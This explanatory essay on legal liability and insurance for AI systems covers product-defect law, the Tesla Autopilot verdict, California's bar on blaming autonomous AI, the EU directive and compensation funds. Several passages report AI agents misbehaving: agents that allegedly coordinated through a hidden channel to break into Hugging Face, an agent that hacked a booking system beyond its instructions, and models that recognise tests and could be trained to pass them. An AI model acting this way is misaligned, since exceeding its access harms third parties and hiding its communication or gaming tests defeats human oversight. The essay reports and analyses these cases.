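Some developers publish a model's weights so that people can run it on their own computers. The developer can then no longer see how people use the model, refuse a request or correct a fault. Ramakrishnan notes that users can also remove the safeguards by training the model further, and may find previously unknown ways to get more out of it. The comparison with guns and fertiliser fits these models much better than those that developers run themselves.

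Developers who publish their models' weights are no less responsible for misuse because they can't prevent it, since they chose to give up that control. A shopkeeper who leaves a crate of guns in the street is at fault precisely because he can't control who takes one. The developers' responsibility therefore depends mainly on the decision to publish, including what their tests had shown, what they expected people to do with the safeguards removed, and whether they could have released the model in stages. Developers who keep their weights private have to guard against theft because they couldn't control how stolen weights were used.

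Publication also has benefits that a court should count. Outside researchers can study the model's internal workings, and the largest companies may have less control over the technology. Some people in the industry, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng, have argued that only those who build particular applications should be liable, not those who make the underlying model. Ramakrishnan rejects this, but he would not hold the original developer liable for every later change either. If a university carelessly adapts a model for diagnosing rare diseases and a patient suffers, he thinks the university should answer for it, unless the developer had reason to expect the carelessness.

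The contribution test can count for or against the developer. If equally capable models are already available to download, releasing another adds little to what a criminal can do. But the first model to give untrained people a dangerous ability adds a great deal, and its developer can't recall it once people have downloaded it. If the developer offered such a model only through its own service for some months, it would see how people try to misuse it while it could still refuse them.

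## Does passing the required tests excuse a developer in law?

Passing the required tests usually doesn't excuse a developer, though it helps. American courts treat compliance with a safety standard as evidence that a company took care, but a jury may still decide that a careful company would have done more. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company generally has to comply with regulations to avoid liability, but that compliance alone is not enough. A violation counts for more than compliance, because courts often treat it as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if a company breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent.

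Following the custom of an industry is not a complete defence either. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed the weather warnings that led other tugs to take shelter in harbour. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer that has met only its own release criteria has a weaker excuse than the tugs' owner, who could point to what other companies did.

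A legislature can make compliance a full defence. In 2008 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim over a heart catheter that burst during an operation. The catheter had passed the government's most demanding review, and a federal law shields such devices from most claims under state law. A year later the court upheld an award to Diana Levine, a musician who lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The government had approved the drug's warning label, but Congress had passed no equivalent law for drugs, and it has passed none for AI models.

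Some states take a middle course. Florida courts presume that a product is not defective if it met government safety standards designed to prevent the harm in question, but the victim can rebut that presumption.

### When is software defective?

Product liability lets a victim sue over a defective product, sometimes without proving that its maker was careless. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software counts as a product, and the most common answer was that it did not unless it was part of a physical object. Courts have since become more willing to treat software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother who blamed the Character.AI chatbot for her son's suicide bring product claims over the app's design, but not over the ideas it expressed. In October 2026 VandeHei and Allen reported in *Behind the Curtain* that chatbots were "being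 treated as products".

A product has a manufacturing defect if something went wrong when the company made that particular copy, for example if a robot left the factory with a loose blade. The maker is liable however carefully it inspected the robots. A design defect affects every copy. Florida courts decide whether a design is defective by asking whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A product can also be defective if its maker did not adequately warn people of a danger that was not obvious.

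The weeding robot that identified weeds by colour is hard to classify. Every copy had the same weights, so none differed from the rest. But the developer wanted a robot that recognised thistles, and training produced one that cut anything with dark leaves, so one could argue that the training had departed from the design. If courts accepted this, developers would be liable for unwanted learned behaviour however well they had tested for it. The claimants in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash, suggested something similar, but the judge dismissed that claim because they had no evidence that the car differed from Tesla's intended design.

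Faults in a learned model are therefore more likely to count as design defects. The victim has to show, for example, that training the robot on photographs taken at dusk would have made it safer, but does not have to explain the model's weights. A good test record helps the developer argue that the risk was not foreseeable or that the alternative design was not worth its cost. It is less relevant to what consumers expected, because few of them have read the test results.

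Sometimes the accident itself is good evidence of fault. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of a driverless car that runs a red light. She thinks a court could reasonably infer fault from that without examining the car's data.

### The driver who dropped his phone

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to watch the road. It kept the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo survived with severe injuries.

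The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) cites data showing that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but neither sounded an alarm nor braked. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash, when the car was less than 50 metres away, and showed a visual alert. The alert was of little use to the driver, who was looking for his phone on the floor.

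Tesla argued that McGee should have intervened. He admitted that watching the road was his job, and that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds before reaching it at his speed. Tesla also argued that its design met the industry standards of 2019. Guidance from the Society of Automotive Engineers left drivers to decide when to use such features.

The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla had made this kind of carelessness more likely. According to the owner's manual, Autopilot's steering was only for highways and similar roads, but Tesla let drivers use it elsewhere. Cadillac restricted its equivalent system to such roads, and the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended limits of this kind in 2017. In the three months McGee owned the car, Autopilot locked him out 23 times for not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and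 back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot.

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom sent the main claims to a jury. She reasoned that an accident can have several causes, so McGee's fault did not clear Tesla if its design had led him to rely on the car too much. She also rejected Tesla's argument that it had no duty to warn of an obvious danger. Everyone knows that driving without looking is dangerous, but she asked whether everyone knew that relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was dangerous. As in the case of the boy and the paraffin lamp, much depended on how one described the danger.

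The messages on the car's screen told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel but did not mention that someone could die if he didn't. Judge Bloom regarded them as instructions, not warnings. The manual did mention death, but McGee had not read it, and she left the jury to decide whether Tesla had made it too hard to find.

One of the victims' experts could not say which of the car's interconnected systems caused its failure to brake. The case survived because its main claims concerned simpler matters, such as where the car allowed drivers to use Autopilot and how it checked that they were paying attention. Other victims of learning systems may also find it easier to challenge the ordinary safeguards around a model than to explain what happened inside it.

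### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury put a third of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was 19.5 million dollars for Benavides Leon's estate and 23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added 200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in August 2026.

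It mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that Tesla had sometimes succeeded in blaming the driver, and had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. After the verdict, Marquette University Law School pointed out that if McGee himself had sued, he would have recovered nothing in most states under the same division of fault.

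The best case for Tesla is in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the business lobby filed with three other trade groups. They argue that the car met or exceeded every industry standard of its time, and that Florida law judges a design by the knowledge available when the company made it. Jurors who have since got used to better technology may forget how new the car's technology was in 2019. Extra features can also add risks, because a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may brake for hazards that aren't there, and the car behind may hit it. Their most worrying claim is that Tesla might have faced less liability if it had offered no driver assistance at all, even though such features can save lives.

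That would be a bad incentive, but the victims objected to Tesla letting people use Autopilot on roads its own manual ruled out, not to its use on motorways. Cadillac's system is evidence that a company could prevent such use in 2019. It is harder to say whether preventing it would have made any difference, since the victims' own experts accepted that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot.

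The trade groups have a stronger argument about the punitive damages. Florida courts seldom award these against a manufacturer that met industry standards, and in 2025 a state appeals court refused to allow them in a case about another Autopilot crash. If the federal appeals court agrees, Tesla could still owe about 43 million dollars in compensation, but not the 200 million in punitive damages. Meeting a standard may therefore protect a company from punitive damages but not from having to compensate victims.

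### Blaming the machine

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline later refused the discount, saying he should have applied before the flight. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

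California has since barred that kind of argument by statute. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither a farmer whose robot strayed into his neighbour's field nor the robot's developer could use this defence.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no case in which a defendant had won with this defence. Legislators wanted to rule it out before anyone succeeded with it. Two business groups objected that courts might read the bill as a ban on any evidence about an AI system, including evidence that someone else was at fault. Amendments in September 2025 addressed this objection. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), defendants can still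 present any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can show that another person was partly to blame.

Under the section, a developer in California can no longer argue that the machine's independence is in itself an excuse. But the developer can still argue that it tested the machine carefully and that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and the claimant still has to prove every part of the case.

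### The LASST suit

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), is relying on the section in a suit against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. It filed the suit in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, several weeks before California filed its own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*, reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws. LASST alleges in its complaint that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 of them took part in the attack. It wants the court to forbid OpenAI from entering other people's computers without permission, including through its agents, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

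Section 1714.46 should stop OpenAI from simply blaming the agents, but it may not decide the case. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's staff caused this knowingly or through wilful blindness. Section 1714.46 does not treat an agent's knowledge as the company's, so LASST may need to prove what people at OpenAI knew. The warnings in May, June and early July could be important evidence.

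LASST also has to show that it was harmed itself, because Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. It says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. OpenAI may reply that an advocacy group's decision to work on a problem is not a harm the law protects it from. If the court agrees, the case could end without a ruling on who is responsible for a runaway agent.

### Europe's new rules

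The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law, and products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or the developer's. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

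Under the directive, a victim does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts have to consider whether the product met its safety requirements, but a product that met them can still be defective. A manufacturer can escape liability if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect. This defence protects a developer who had to build something dangerous to comply with the law, but not one whose compulsory tests failed to reveal the danger.

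Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. If Matthias's lift had learned to close its doors too soon and broken the executive's arm, the manufacturer could not avoid liability by pointing out that the lift had learned this after the sale.

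The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not property used only for business. The farmer would therefore get nothing under it for his lettuces, though a neighbour could claim if the robot cut down the family's vegetable patch.

Manufacturers remain responsible after a sale for the software they still control. If an update makes a product dangerous, or the manufacturer fails to supply an update needed for safety, the manufacturer cannot escape liability by proving that the product was safe when it was sold. This would matter if an update like the one that caused Waymo's cars to drive past school buses led to an injury in Europe.

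Under the directive, a manufacturer owes the victim full compensation even if a third party's carelessness contributed to the accident. If a European court had found the car in the Key Largo crash defective, Tesla would have had to pay McGee's two-thirds of the compensation as well as its own third, then try to recover his share from him. The directive does not, however, provide for punitive damages.

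Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a compulsory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

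### What nobody could have discovered

The development risk defence is the closest the directive comes to excusing careful testing. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

The defence is hard to use because it depends on the knowledge a manufacturer could have had, even if it didn't have it. In 1997 the European Court of Justice, interpreting the same defence in the older directive, held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to manufacturers, whatever the industry usually does. The court's adviser gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a regional journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to find. A developer that ran all the usual tests therefore could not rely on the defence if an accessible paper described a better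 test that would have revealed the fault.

An English case from 2001 limits the defence further. More than 100 people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but when some of these patients were infected, there was no test to tell which blood did. The judge held that the defence did not apply, because it covers only unknown risks, and this one was known even when nobody could detect the virus in a particular bag.

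A court that followed this reasoning could make the defence almost useless to AI developers. All developers know that a learned model may misclassify something new to it, just as doctors knew that some bags were infected. The robot's developer would answer that the blood service knew which virus was the danger, while nobody knew that the model could misclassify a coated lettuce as a thistle. The developer has the better argument, because the defence would protect nobody if knowing of such a general risk were enough to defeat it. Its argument would be much weaker for red lettuce, since researchers have known for years that image classifiers can rely on colour.

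Under the new directive, scientific knowledge that emerges after a product is sold also counts, for as long as the manufacturer still controls the product. A developer that can update its robots therefore can't rely on a problem having been unknown at the time of sale once somebody has published it.

Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defence at all, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. The new directive lets member states keep such exceptions. They can also add exceptions for particular kinds of product, provided the new exceptions are proportionate and serve the public interest, so a country could try to remove the defence for some AI systems.

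The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people whose claims depend on proving that someone was at fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness had led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims that fall outside the product directive, such as the farmer's, still depend mostly on each country's law.

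### Google's summaries

Damage to a reputation also falls outside the product directive, but other laws may cover it. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the summaries that its AI writes above search results. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the court rejected Google's arguments that users can check the summaries themselves and that they generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities, not as other people's words that Google passes on.

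The ruling suggests that a general warning about mistakes may not protect a company, just as Tesla's instructions did not. A good average score may not help much either, because a person whom one summary falsely calls a criminal gains nothing from the accuracy of the others. Schneier cites tests that found errors in about 10 per cent of summaries, and calculates that this would mean 16,000 wrong summaries a second, assuming every search produces a summary. Even if Google cut the error rate to 0.1 per cent, the same calculation would give about 160 a second.

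Schneier thinks companies should be liable for AI systems as they are for employees, since they could otherwise avoid liability by replacing people with software. This is a good argument against treating the machine as separately responsible. But an employer is usually liable only when the employee was at fault, and the comparison doesn't establish what should count as fault in a machine. If the German ruling stands, a company that publishes a machine's statements in its own name may be treated as if it had written them.

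### Should the law offer an excuse?

American legislators have proposed moving the law in both directions. Three of the bills in the table would protect developers that meet certain conditions. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the fourth, the SAFE AI Act, which is a discussion draft in Congress.

| Proposal | Condition | Effect on the developer's liability |
|---|---|---|
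| RISE Act (US Senate, 2025) | Publish documents on how the model works, its tests and its known failures, and keep them up to date | No liability for errors when professionals such as doctors use it for clients, unless the developer was reckless or committed wilful misconduct |
| SB 813 (California, 2025) | Obtain a certificate from a private body that the attorney general has approved | A presumption against liability, which the victim can rebut |
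| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | Publish safety and transparency reports | No liability for the largest disasters, unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, 2026) | None | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

Axios describes a minor case that shows what the SAFE AI Act could change. An Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else, which he had not asked it to do. The person who lost a place would struggle to prove that the developer had been careless, but under a rule like the draft Act's, the developer would be liable anyway. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI companies under current law if they think AI is useful to society, so such a change would probably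 have to come from legislators.

The Illinois bill would do almost the opposite of the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which makes developers strictly liable for catastrophes of about the same size. The Illinois bill is hard to defend because developers already have the least financial reason to prevent disasters that would bankrupt them, and it would weaken that reason further in exchange for a published report. The RISE Act makes more sense, because a doctor can check a suggested diagnosis before acting on it. But it would create a moral crumple zone by leaving the doctor to answer for faults that only the developer could have found.

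The best argument for some kind of excuse is that developers need to know in advance what the law requires. At present, a company can do everything its regulators and competitors consider necessary and still lose at trial, where the jury knows how things turned out and may be swayed by hindsight bias, which can't affect a standard written beforehand.

Excusing developers could also encourage them to be open about failures. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push for less openness, because claimants can quote a developer's own warnings in court. If publishing failures earned some protection, as it would under the RISE Act, developers would have a reason to keep doing it.

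The main argument against letting developers off for passing the required tests is that no existing test is reliable enough to justify an excuse. Suppose the law excused any developer whose chatbot gave no dangerous medical advice in 3,000 test conversations. By the rule of three, the chatbot might still give dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000. Over a million such conversations, about 1,000 people could get dangerous advice and have nobody to sue.

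If passing a test gave developers immunity, they would train their models to pass it, and some models can already recognise when they are being tested. Developers would also have no legal reason to do more than the standard required. They could leave out a safeguard that cost less than the harm it prevented, unless someone had thought to require it. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that regulators can fall behind a fast-moving technology or be influenced by the companies they oversee. Courts spread across many states are harder to influence and can judge each accident on its facts.

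A presumption that victims can rebut, as in SB 813 and Florida's existing law, is easier to justify than immunity. It would reward developers for testing and give them some protection from hindsight, but a victim could still win by showing that the test was poor or that the developer had ignored a warning. For this to be fair, someone independent should run the test, the developer should disclose known failures, and the presumption should cover only the kind of harm the test was designed to detect. For example, a developer whose robot had passed a compulsory trial at dusk would benefit from the presumption in a case about hoses cut at dusk, but not in one about red lettuces.

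## Who pays when no one is liable, or the liable party cannot pay?

If nobody is liable for an accident, the victim bears the loss. Suppose a carefully tested robot strays through a hedge and cuts down a neighbour's seedlings, and a court decides that no one could have foreseen it. The neighbour has to replace the seedlings at his own expense. Someone with a good claim against a bankrupt developer may end up no better off. Some public services reduce the loss when people are injured, though they do not cover damaged property such as the seedlings. British hospitals treat accident victims free of charge, and since 1974 New Zealand has compensated people for almost all accidental injuries, whoever was at fault.

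In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck, which is how a deliberate gamble turns out, from brute luck, which is what happens to people who took no such gamble. If a weeding robot ruins crops on two farms, its owner has bad option luck but his neighbour has bad brute luck, so it seems unfair to leave the neighbour with the loss. Dworkin added that insurance can turn brute luck into option luck. If the neighbour could have insured his seedlings cheaply and chose not to, he gambled too. But he would have had to pay for protection against a machine that benefits only the farm next door, and he may not be able to buy it at all.

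### Why unpredictable failures are hard to insure

Insurance replaces a small chance of a large loss with a small, certain payment. If each of 1,000 farms has a 1 per cent chance of losing 100,000 dollars this year, the average loss is 1,000 dollars a farm. Many farmers would pay slightly more than that to avoid the risk of ruin. Insurance works if the insurer can estimate the chance of a loss and the losses do not all happen at once.

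Insurers usually estimate the chance of an accident from past claims, and a new system has none. If 300 robots work for a year without an accident, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on each robot's yearly chance of one, so the right premium could be anything from a few dollars to about 1,000. By the time the insurer knows more, the developer may have replaced the model. The size of a claim is also hard to estimate. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) lists losses connected with generative AI that range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada owed a passenger to Anthropic's copyright settlement of 1.5 billion US dollars.

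A flaw in a widely used model causes a worse problem because it can affect every customer at once. The table compares two groups of 1,000 farms with the same average loss.

| | Independent losses | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Each farm has its own 1% chance of losing $100,000 | There is a 1% chance that every farm loses $100,000 |
| Average claims per year | $1 million | $1 million |
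| A typical year | About 10 claims | No claims |
| Money the insurer needs available | About $2 million | $100 million |
| Yearly cost of that money, per farm | About $50 | About $5,000 |

If losses were independent, claims would exceed 2 million dollars in fewer than one year in 500. The last row assumes that investors want a 5 per cent annual return on the money they provide beyond the average claims. Farms that share a flaw would therefore pay nearly six times as much as farms with independent losses to insure the same average loss.

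Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If one customer's loss has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and any two customers' losses have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average loss among $n$ customers is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

When the correlation $\rho$ between customers' losses is zero, an insurer can make the uncertainty in its average loss per customer as small as it likes by adding customers. When $\rho$ is positive, that uncertainty never falls below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single customer's loss. With a correlation of only 0.05, an insurer with a million customers still has 22 per cent of the uncertainty it would have with one.

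*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of deployments depend on underlying models from three providers. An insurer that covers a hospital, a law firm and an online shop may therefore be insuring the same model three times.

### What insurers are doing

Until recently, ordinary business insurance often covered losses from AI because the policies did not exclude them. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI.

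Rosanes (2026) writes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim about the whole job. By the end of July 2026, an insurance marketplace had counted 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions, up from none a year earlier, and 2,369 were already in force. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies.

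These figures do not measure how many businesses have lost cover. AIG, for example, obtained the right to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to use it. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still do not mention AI, which leaves claims open to dispute. Some British insurers have started to cover AI explicitly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

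The standard exclusion would probably not affect the weeding robot, which recognises plants but does not generate anything. A broader exclusion proposed by the insurer W. R. Berkley would apply to any "actual or alleged use" of AI.

Businesses can buy specialist cover instead. Munich Re, a German insurer, agrees on an error rate with the customer and pays if the system does worse. This suits a system whose errors are easy to count, but an error rate can't be set for a failure nobody has imagined. According to Allen, specialist policies generally pay no more than 25 to 50 million dollars per customer.

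The largest developers need far more than that. OpenAI reportedly has up to 300 million dollars of cover for emerging AI risks, and Anthropic is paying its copyright settlement from its own funds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a severe incident.

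Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, though it separately protects customers against some intellectual property claims. A small shop that paid $3,000 in that period could recover at most $3,000 for most other losses. These terms do not bind a stranger harmed by the shop's chatbot, who can still sue OpenAI. But the stranger may find it easier to prove a case against the shop, which may have little money and no insurance.

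The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries will prove exaggerated. They argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a specialist market will grow, as it did for cyberattacks. They may be right about ordinary losses, but the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and losses from a shared model would still be correlated in a larger market.

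Lawmakers can also require insurance. California requires companies testing driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, but the European Commission left it out of its 2022 liability proposal. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, on the model of nuclear power. If no one were willing to sell the insurance, such a law would amount to a ban.

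### A tax on every vaccine

The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program pays people for vaccine injuries whether or not the manufacturer was careless. Congress created it in 1986, when lawsuits were driving companies out of the vaccine business. Someone who believes a vaccine injured them files a petition against the government. If the injury is on an official list and meets the list's conditions, such as appearing within a set time, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause.

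A tax of 75 cents a dose, or more for vaccines against several diseases, pays for the programme. The fund holds about 4.6 billion dollars, according to the reference site PolicyRisk. Awards cover medical costs, lost earnings and up to 250,000 dollars for pain and suffering. Families can receive 250,000 dollars for a death. In return, the law protects manufacturers from most lawsuits.

*Data & Statistics* (2026), published by HRSA, the government agency that runs the programme, reports that 13,310 of the 26,670 petitions decided since 1988 succeeded, and that payments total about 5.6 billion dollars. Petitions filed between 2006 and 2024 led to about two awards per million doses. About 60 per cent of compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. The scheme is lenient about proof, but a decision takes two to three years on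 average.

A second American scheme, for Covid vaccines and other emergency treatments, has a much worse record. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that the scheme had paid 90 of 14,760 claims by June 2026. The scheme gives people only a year to apply, does not pay their lawyers and allows no appeal to a court. A no-fault scheme does little for victims if its other conditions are too strict.

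A similar fund for AI would need something to tax and a list of harms that courts could presume an AI had caused. Both would be easy for weeding robots, since the developer could pay a charge on each robot sold and the robot's records would show where it had cut. For a chatbot, the charge might be small. If bad medical advice killed ten people in a billion conversations, paying each family 250,000 dollars would cost a quarter of a cent per conversation. Establishing what caused a death would be much harder, especially for a suicide that followed months of conversation and years of illness. Protecting AI developers from lawsuits would also be harder to justify than protecting vaccine makers, because vaccines must pass a demanding government review before sale and most AI models do not.

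### Reactors that insure one another

Private insurers would not take on the whole risk of the first commercial reactors in the United States, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has since extended it to 2065. Under the Act, each large plant buys about 500 million dollars of private insurance. If an accident costs more, reactor operators across the country must contribute up to about 158 million dollars per reactor, which brings the total to roughly 16 billion dollars. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide what to do about any remaining losses. If the regulator declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator cannot defend itself by arguing that it was careful.

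Insurers paid about 71 million dollars after the Three Mile Island accident, and no accident has yet drawn on the second layer. The regulator did not declare even Three Mile Island extraordinary, so the no-fault rule has never applied. The limit might also be too low, since compensation for the Fukushima disaster in Japan has passed 10 trillion yen, several times the American limit.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, regards the nuclear scheme as a successful precedent for AI, though not a full substitute for regulation. Allen objects that there are only about a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator, whereas a flawed model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses. This is a good reason not to copy the scheme for every company that uses AI, but a weaker objection to a pool of the few companies that develop the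 most powerful models.

Six such developers would have to promise about 2.5 billion dollars each to match the nuclear industry's second layer. Lawmakers would also have to decide which events the pool covers, and investigators would need a way to trace the harm to a model. The pool could give its members a reason to check on one another. After Three Mile Island, American reactor operators founded an organisation to inspect one another's plants.

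### Britain's insurer pays first

Britain chose a simpler method for self-driving cars in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the injured, who do not have to prove fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally responsible. If nobody was, the insurer spreads the loss across its customers' premiums.

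The Act sets no limit on compensation for injuries, but caps payments for property damage at 1.2 million pounds per accident. Victims whose own carelessness contributed to the accident may receive less. The rule took effect in 2021, but the government approved no cars as self-driving for years afterwards, so few, if any, claims have been recorded under it.

To extend this approach to other learning systems, a government would have to make insurance compulsory for something that people can identify. A weeding robot could carry a registration plate, so that a neighbour it harmed could claim from its insurer without having to examine its weights. An AI agent on a rented server has no plate, but a fund could compensate people robbed by an agent that nobody can trace. British motor insurers already pay into a similar fund for people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A fund for AI agents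 would need some protection against false claims, because a stolen password leaves less evidence than a physical injury.

### Does a common pool make developers careless?

The main objection to these schemes is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $300,000 and prevents $500,000 of expected harm. A developer that pays for its own accidents will buy it. If ten developers share all accident costs equally, the safeguard saves its buyer only $50,000, so none of them has a financial reason to buy it.

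Insurers can restore the developer's reason to buy safeguards by charging each developer according to its own risk. If the safeguard reduces the premium by 500,000 dollars, it is worth buying again. But the insurer must be able to tell good safeguards from bad ones. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, suggest using a system's test results to set premiums. This would work better for common failures than for those too rare to appear in tests.

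Other kinds of insurance have a mixed record of improving safety. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address the dangers of electricity, and insurers' crash tests have influenced car design for decades. The record of cyber insurance is less encouraging. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's website, says it has improved security by offering lower premiums for better safeguards. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study Allen summarises, concluded that insurers competed on price, enforced their requirements inconsistently and may have helped to finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. Their study is the better guide, because discounts based on questionnaire answers do not show that security improved.

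Insurers may have more reason to investigate risks if they face very large losses themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that compulsory cover for catastrophes would lead them to study and reduce the risk before claims arise. It also warns that a cap on liability would lower premiums but might increase moral hazard. For losses beyond any insurer's means, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes the government as insurer of last resort, and doubts that Weil's extra damages for near misses would make developers much more careful. But it acknowledges that a government agency would struggle to price the insurance correctly, because developers would know much more about the risk.

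A fund can pay the victim first and then recover the money from a developer that was at fault, as British insurers can. A careless developer would still pay, unless it had gone bankrupt. An insurer with claims from 50 ruined fields would also be better placed to prove a fault than a farmer with only one.

If nobody was careless, the fund recovers nothing. A charge on each robot sold would still give the developer some reason to consider the remaining harm. Raising the charge for developers with more past claims would strengthen that reason. Before a first disaster, however, there are no past claims, so the fund would have to inspect the developer's safety work to set a sensible charge.
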